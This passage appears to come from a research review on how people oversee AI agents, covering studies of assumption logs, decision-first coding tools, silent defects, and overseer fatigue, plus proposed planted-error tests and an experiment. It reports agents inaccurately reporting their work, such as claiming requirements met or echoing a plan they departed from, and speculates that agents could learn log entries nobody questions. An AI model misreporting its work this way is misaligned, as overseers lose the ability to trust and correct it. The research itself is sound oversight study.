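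| Measure | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when catching an error | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The first three intervals include zero, so the new interface may have made no difference to accuracy or speed. It could also have had a large effect on accuracy that the study was too small to detect. If a log raised the share of errors caught from 54% to 74%, a study would need about 90 wrong answers per interface, instead of 24, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

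The rise in confidence is the clearest result, but its interval only just excludes zero, and it is one of many comparisons. It is also based on 11 missed errors with each interface, which the calculation treats as independent even though some came from the same person. The finding is worth taking seriously as a warning, but it needs repeating with more people.

Another weakness of the speed comparison is that it covers only the errors people caught, which may have differed between the two interfaces. If people caught more of the easy errors and fewer of the hard ones with the new interface, the average time could fall without anyone working faster.

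### Why a reasonable process misled people

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." This may be why the flowchart, which focuses on the process, did worst.

A sensible plan can still go wrong in one step, and a summary can hide that step. For example, the mailing list agent's process looks fine to anyone who isn't thinking about the shops' separate tills.

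People gave this explanation less often in the third study, but the requirements and assumptions could mislead them in the same way. One participant judged the result correct because the planning steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense. But an assumption can make sense and still be false, like A3, the assumption that the orders table holds every purchase.

The ticks may have made this worse. The researchers wrote the requirements and assumptions by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent was wrong to report that it had been met. For the mailing list, "every deleted customer has bought nothing for 12 months" would have had a tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that such ticks may have raised confidence, but they did not test the interface without ticks.

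The experiment also gave participants little opportunity to benefit from seeing assumptions. The questions came from a benchmark with one accepted answer each, so participants were judging somebody else's request. A participant who sees "assumes the records are not needed" has no way of telling whether that is wrong, unlike a manager who knows whether she wants to keep them. Several participants said that assumptions would be more useful in everyday work, and three disagreed with some of the agent's choices and would have changed them for their own use. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

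### Making the decisions beforehand

Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, had better results with a tool that asks about assumptions before the agent acts on them. Aporia is an extension for a code editor. A programmer states a goal, and the tool handles each decision in three linked forms:

1. A yes-or-no question, with arguments for each answer and links to the relevant code. The programmer can add a comment.
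2. An entry in a list called the Decision Bank, which the programmer can edit. The programmer can also add decisions that the tool didn't ask about.
3. A set of tests that check whether the finished code follows the decision.

For the mailing list, the question might be "Should the company keep the records of customers who leave the list?" If the manager answered yes, the tool would add the answer to the Decision Bank and write a test that counts the records before and after.

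Fourteen programmers, six professionals and eight students, extended a program for managing academic conferences. Each did one 25-minute task with Aporia and one with Claude Code, which usually writes a plan for the programmer to approve. Both tools used the same model. One task was to decide who could see which details of a submitted paper, and the other was to rank suitable reviewers.

Afterwards, without looking at the code, participants described the rules their program followed. Kasibatla and colleagues turned each description into a grid, filled in a second grid from the code, and compared the two. For the first task, a cell might record whether a paper's authors could see its reviewers' names. The researchers counted a mismatch when one participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing but the code let those users open the paper's PDF.

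With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules that people described did not match the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. People described 10 or 11 rules on average, so this is about 0.5 mistaken beliefs per person with Aporia and 1.3 with Claude Code. People also left out fewer of the rules in their programs (1.7 with Aporia, 2.6 with Claude Code), though that difference could be due to chance.

Participants made about three times as many decisions with Aporia as with the other tool, and nine of them said it had raised issues they had not thought of. They rated the two tools as about equally demanding. But one participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of Aporia's questions. Most did not always look at the tests, which they found too long, and relied instead on the Decision Bank, which they could read at a glance.

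### Timing, task or measure?

Aporia's results look much better than those of the new Magentic-UI interface, and there are at least three possible reasons.

One difference is timing. Aporia's users made decisions before the agent wrote any code, and their answers changed what it wrote. The people judging Magentic-UI's answers read about assumptions after the work was finished, when they could only accept or reject them. People can also skim a list of assumptions and agree with all of it, but they have to answer a question, and answering makes the decision easier to remember.

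The tasks differed too. Aporia's users worked on open-ended designs, where their own preferences settled most of the questions. The web tasks each had one correct answer, and the agent might get it wrong by misreading a page, which no list of preferences would reveal.

The third possibility is the measure. Kasibatla and colleagues scored how well people's beliefs matched the code, not whether people found errors. A programmer who decided that all authors could see their reviewers' names, and whose code allowed it, would score a match even if this was a bad rule for a conference. The match could also improve without anyone understanding the code better. Aporia's tests push the agent to follow the programmer's decisions, so a programmer who remembers those decisions will describe the code correctly.

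The Aporia study did not measure calibration either. Participants rated their confidence before and after answering detailed questions about their design, and the two ratings correlated more strongly when they used Aporia (0.70) than when they used Claude Code (0.26). This shows that their confidence was steadier with Aporia, but not whether it was justified.

Results from a third tool suggest that the benefit of a display depends a good deal on what is measured. VibeTrace draws a coding agent's steps as a diagram, with failed actions in red. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people what an agent had done and where it had gone wrong. Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with the diagram and 76% with ordinary logs, and the diagram took them less than half the time (44 seconds against 100). The display did improve accuracy here, but failed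 actions are already recorded in the trace, and the diagram makes them easier to find. When the mailing list agent acted on A3, every action succeeded, so a diagram like this would have shown nothing in red.

The Aporia and Magentic-UI studies differ in all three respects, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. Timing seems to be part of the explanation, since a manager who says "keep the records" before the deletion has no error to find afterwards. But early questions help only with the assumptions they cover, and Aporia might never ask whether the company has shops.

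### Confident misses

People can miss errors while feeling very confident, even without seeing a log. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

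Participants fixed 28 of these 71 silent defects (one task had no usable result). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed it, since they averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they did and 5.8 minutes on the others.

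Dissanayake and colleagues also worked out where the checking broke down:

| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came from less specific checking. Most participants made some effort, but many reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this error, because the balance should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not.

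A good log entry could help most at this point. Someone who reads "Refunds do not reduce the balance" knows what to test, and anyone who has read the requirements can see that it is wrong. Participants fixed the defect in 26 of the 35 cases (74%) where they had evidence that revealed it. If a log led everyone to such evidence, the share of defects fixed might rise from 39% towards 74%. This estimate is optimistic, because the people who found the evidence unaided were probably better programmers, and an agent that overlooked the refunds would not have logged an assumption about them.

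Feedback improved performance more than calibration. After three tasks, participants learned how well their programs had worked. They fixed 51% of the silent defects in the next three tasks, up from 28% in the first three, though practice may also have contributed. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.2 to 4.1.

### What developers rely on in practice

Experiments ask people to check, but at work they decide for themselves how much checking is worthwhile. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, most of them experienced, about how they supervise coding agents. The developers set limits before giving an agent a task, planned the work with it and reviewed the result afterwards. They rarely watched it work. When reviewing, they used four shortcuts:

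- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons or its summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject.

Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company as the researchers, and the interviews date from mid-2025, so other developers may work differently now. But each shortcut suggests a way to misuse an assumption log. A developer who reads a plan instead of the code could easily read only the log. This would be least safe when the agent had departed from its plan, since Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents' reports then resemble the plan more. The last shortcut is a particular problem for domain assumptions outside the manager's knowledge, such as A4 (that the dates are in UTC).

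Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. If so, a log should not mislead someone who skims it. For instance, it could label an unchecked entry "nobody has checked this" instead of leaving the reader to infer it from a missing tick.

Some people cannot review the code at all. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used agents to build and run the software for a healthcare practice. One agent wrote the code and others reviewed it. She approved each proposed approach before work began, tried out the changes on a private copy and decided what went live. She also chose which lessons the agents would carry into later sessions. The agents had no access to real patient data.

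This worked well for things she could see, such as whether a page behaved as intended. Problems arose with things she could only learn about through other software. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so a check that never ran did not lower the rate.

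An assumption log could reassure people in the same way. "All 12 assumptions confirmed" would be true even if the agent had failed to list a thirteenth. The operator did not trust a test "just because it passes", so she had failures recreated on purpose to see whether the tests would catch them. Her case shows that extra checks also have to be checked, but it is a single case, reconstructed from two interviews and six months of project records, and cannot show that her approach prevented more defects than another would have.

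### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

The experiments lasted an hour or two, but someone who uses an agent at work may supervise it for years. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that prolonged supervision weakens the abilities it requires. People who delegate a task practise it less, so they gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge the result. Long periods in which nothing goes wrong make it hard to stay alert, and frequent approval requests add to overseers' fatigue. They are then least prepared for the rare case in which the agent needs correcting. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

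Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries over ones that make people think. An agent trained this way might learn to write log entries that nobody questions.

The paper considers three objections. People might adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, but agents ask them to authorise actions, not just evaluate results. Better records and explanations might solve the problem, but tired readers rarely study explanations closely and may trust an agent more just because it provides one. More reliable agents might make supervision unnecessary, but according to the paper, current laws and safety rules still require it, and people with different needs will always disagree about what counts as a mistake.

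Their position paper reports no experiment and draws much of its evidence from other kinds of automation and from people's own accounts. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show how fast overseers decline, or whether practice with feedback could prevent it. The short experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some support both to the argument and to the possibility that feedback helps. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task without errors came in between. This suggests that alertness fades quickly, although the second group had only six people. Participants as a whole did better after seeing their results.

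Experience of failure may matter outside the laboratory too. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents go wrong. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible did. The failures users considered most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. The study collected opinions and did not measure what people notice, but the results suggest that an overseer whose agent rarely fails may have little idea what to look for.

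### Planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues propose measuring the decline by adding known mistakes to an agent's output and recording whether the overseer catches them. An overseer who misses mistakes could be given a break, a different task or more training. The researchers cite work on airport baggage screening as a precedent, but have not tried the method on people who supervise agents.

The company could plant several kinds of error to test how an overseer uses a log. An entry that misdescribes what the agent did tests whether she compares the log with the work. A false assumption that is accurately recorded tests whether she recognises that it is false. A false assumption that the agent acts on but the log omits tests whether she looks beyond the entries. An overseer could do well on the first two tests and still fail the third every time.

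Small samples are a problem here too. If an overseer catches 16 of 20 planted errors in January and 10 of 20 in June, the difference could be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the catch rate from 80% to 50%, the company would need nearly 40 planted errors in each period. It could combine the results of several overseers to see whether the group was getting worse, but it would learn little about any one person.

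People who expect planted errors may read more carefully, which is good for oversight but means the test no longer measures how they ordinarily work. If the planted errors all look alike, people may learn to spot those and miss real ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. Using the results to arrange breaks and training, rather than to judge individual performance, would reduce both problems.

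### An experiment to separate the two effects

The evidence so far fits two views of assumption logs. One is that a log may direct attention to choices the overseer would otherwise miss. Participants in the studies of Magentic-UI praised the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors. Not knowing what to test explained many of the missed defects in *Looks Fine to Me*.

A log may also reassure people and limit their attention to what it lists. That would explain why people were more confident about the errors they missed. But two participants became suspicious when they saw few or no assumptions, because they thought the agent must have left something out.

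A log could help an overseer catch the false assumptions it lists but make her miss more of the others. Suppose she catches half of all false assumptions without a log. With one, she catches 80% of those listed but only 35% of those unlisted. She catches more overall if the log lists more than a third of them, and if it lists two-thirds, she catches 65%. But the log could still waste more time than it saves if the unlisted ones were much more serious. Suppose it lists two-thirds, and each unlisted one she misses wastes 1,000 minutes while each listed one she misses wastes 200. Per false assumption, the log then saves an average of 40 minutes by helping her catch listed ones and adds 50 by making her miss unlisted ones.

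An experiment could measure the two effects separately by controlling which errors the log mentions. Each participant would play the manager for 12 requests. A private briefing would explain what she wants and describe the company, including facts the agent doesn't know, such as the shops. The agent would do four requests correctly, get four wrong because of an assumption listed in the log, and get four wrong because of an unlisted one. The researchers would swap the listed and unlisted assumptions between participants, so that neither set was harder to spot. They would randomly assign participants to three groups: one with no log, one that reads the log when the work is finished, and one that answers the same items as questions before the agent starts.

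If the log does only one of the two things, the group that reads it afterwards should differ from the group without a log as follows:

| | Listed errors accepted | Unlisted errors accepted | Confidence in accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log directs attention | Fewer | About the same | About the same |
| The log reassures and narrows attention | About the same | More | Higher |

The test on unlisted errors is the important one, and it needs the most participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 35% in the share of unlisted errors caught, the researchers would need about 170 of these errors per group. With four per participant, each group would need at least 43 people, and probably more, because judgements made by the same person tend to be similar.

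Comparing the group that answers questions first with the group that reads the log afterwards would help explain why Aporia did better. If the first group accepted fewer of the listed errors, that would suggest that timing matters. Participants could also describe from memory what the agent had done, as Aporia's users did. If the log improved these descriptions without helping people catch errors, the choice of measure would explain part of the difference between the earlier studies' results. Half of the log readers could see green ticks beside the assumptions and half could see the list without them, to test whether the list or the ticks cause the false confidence.
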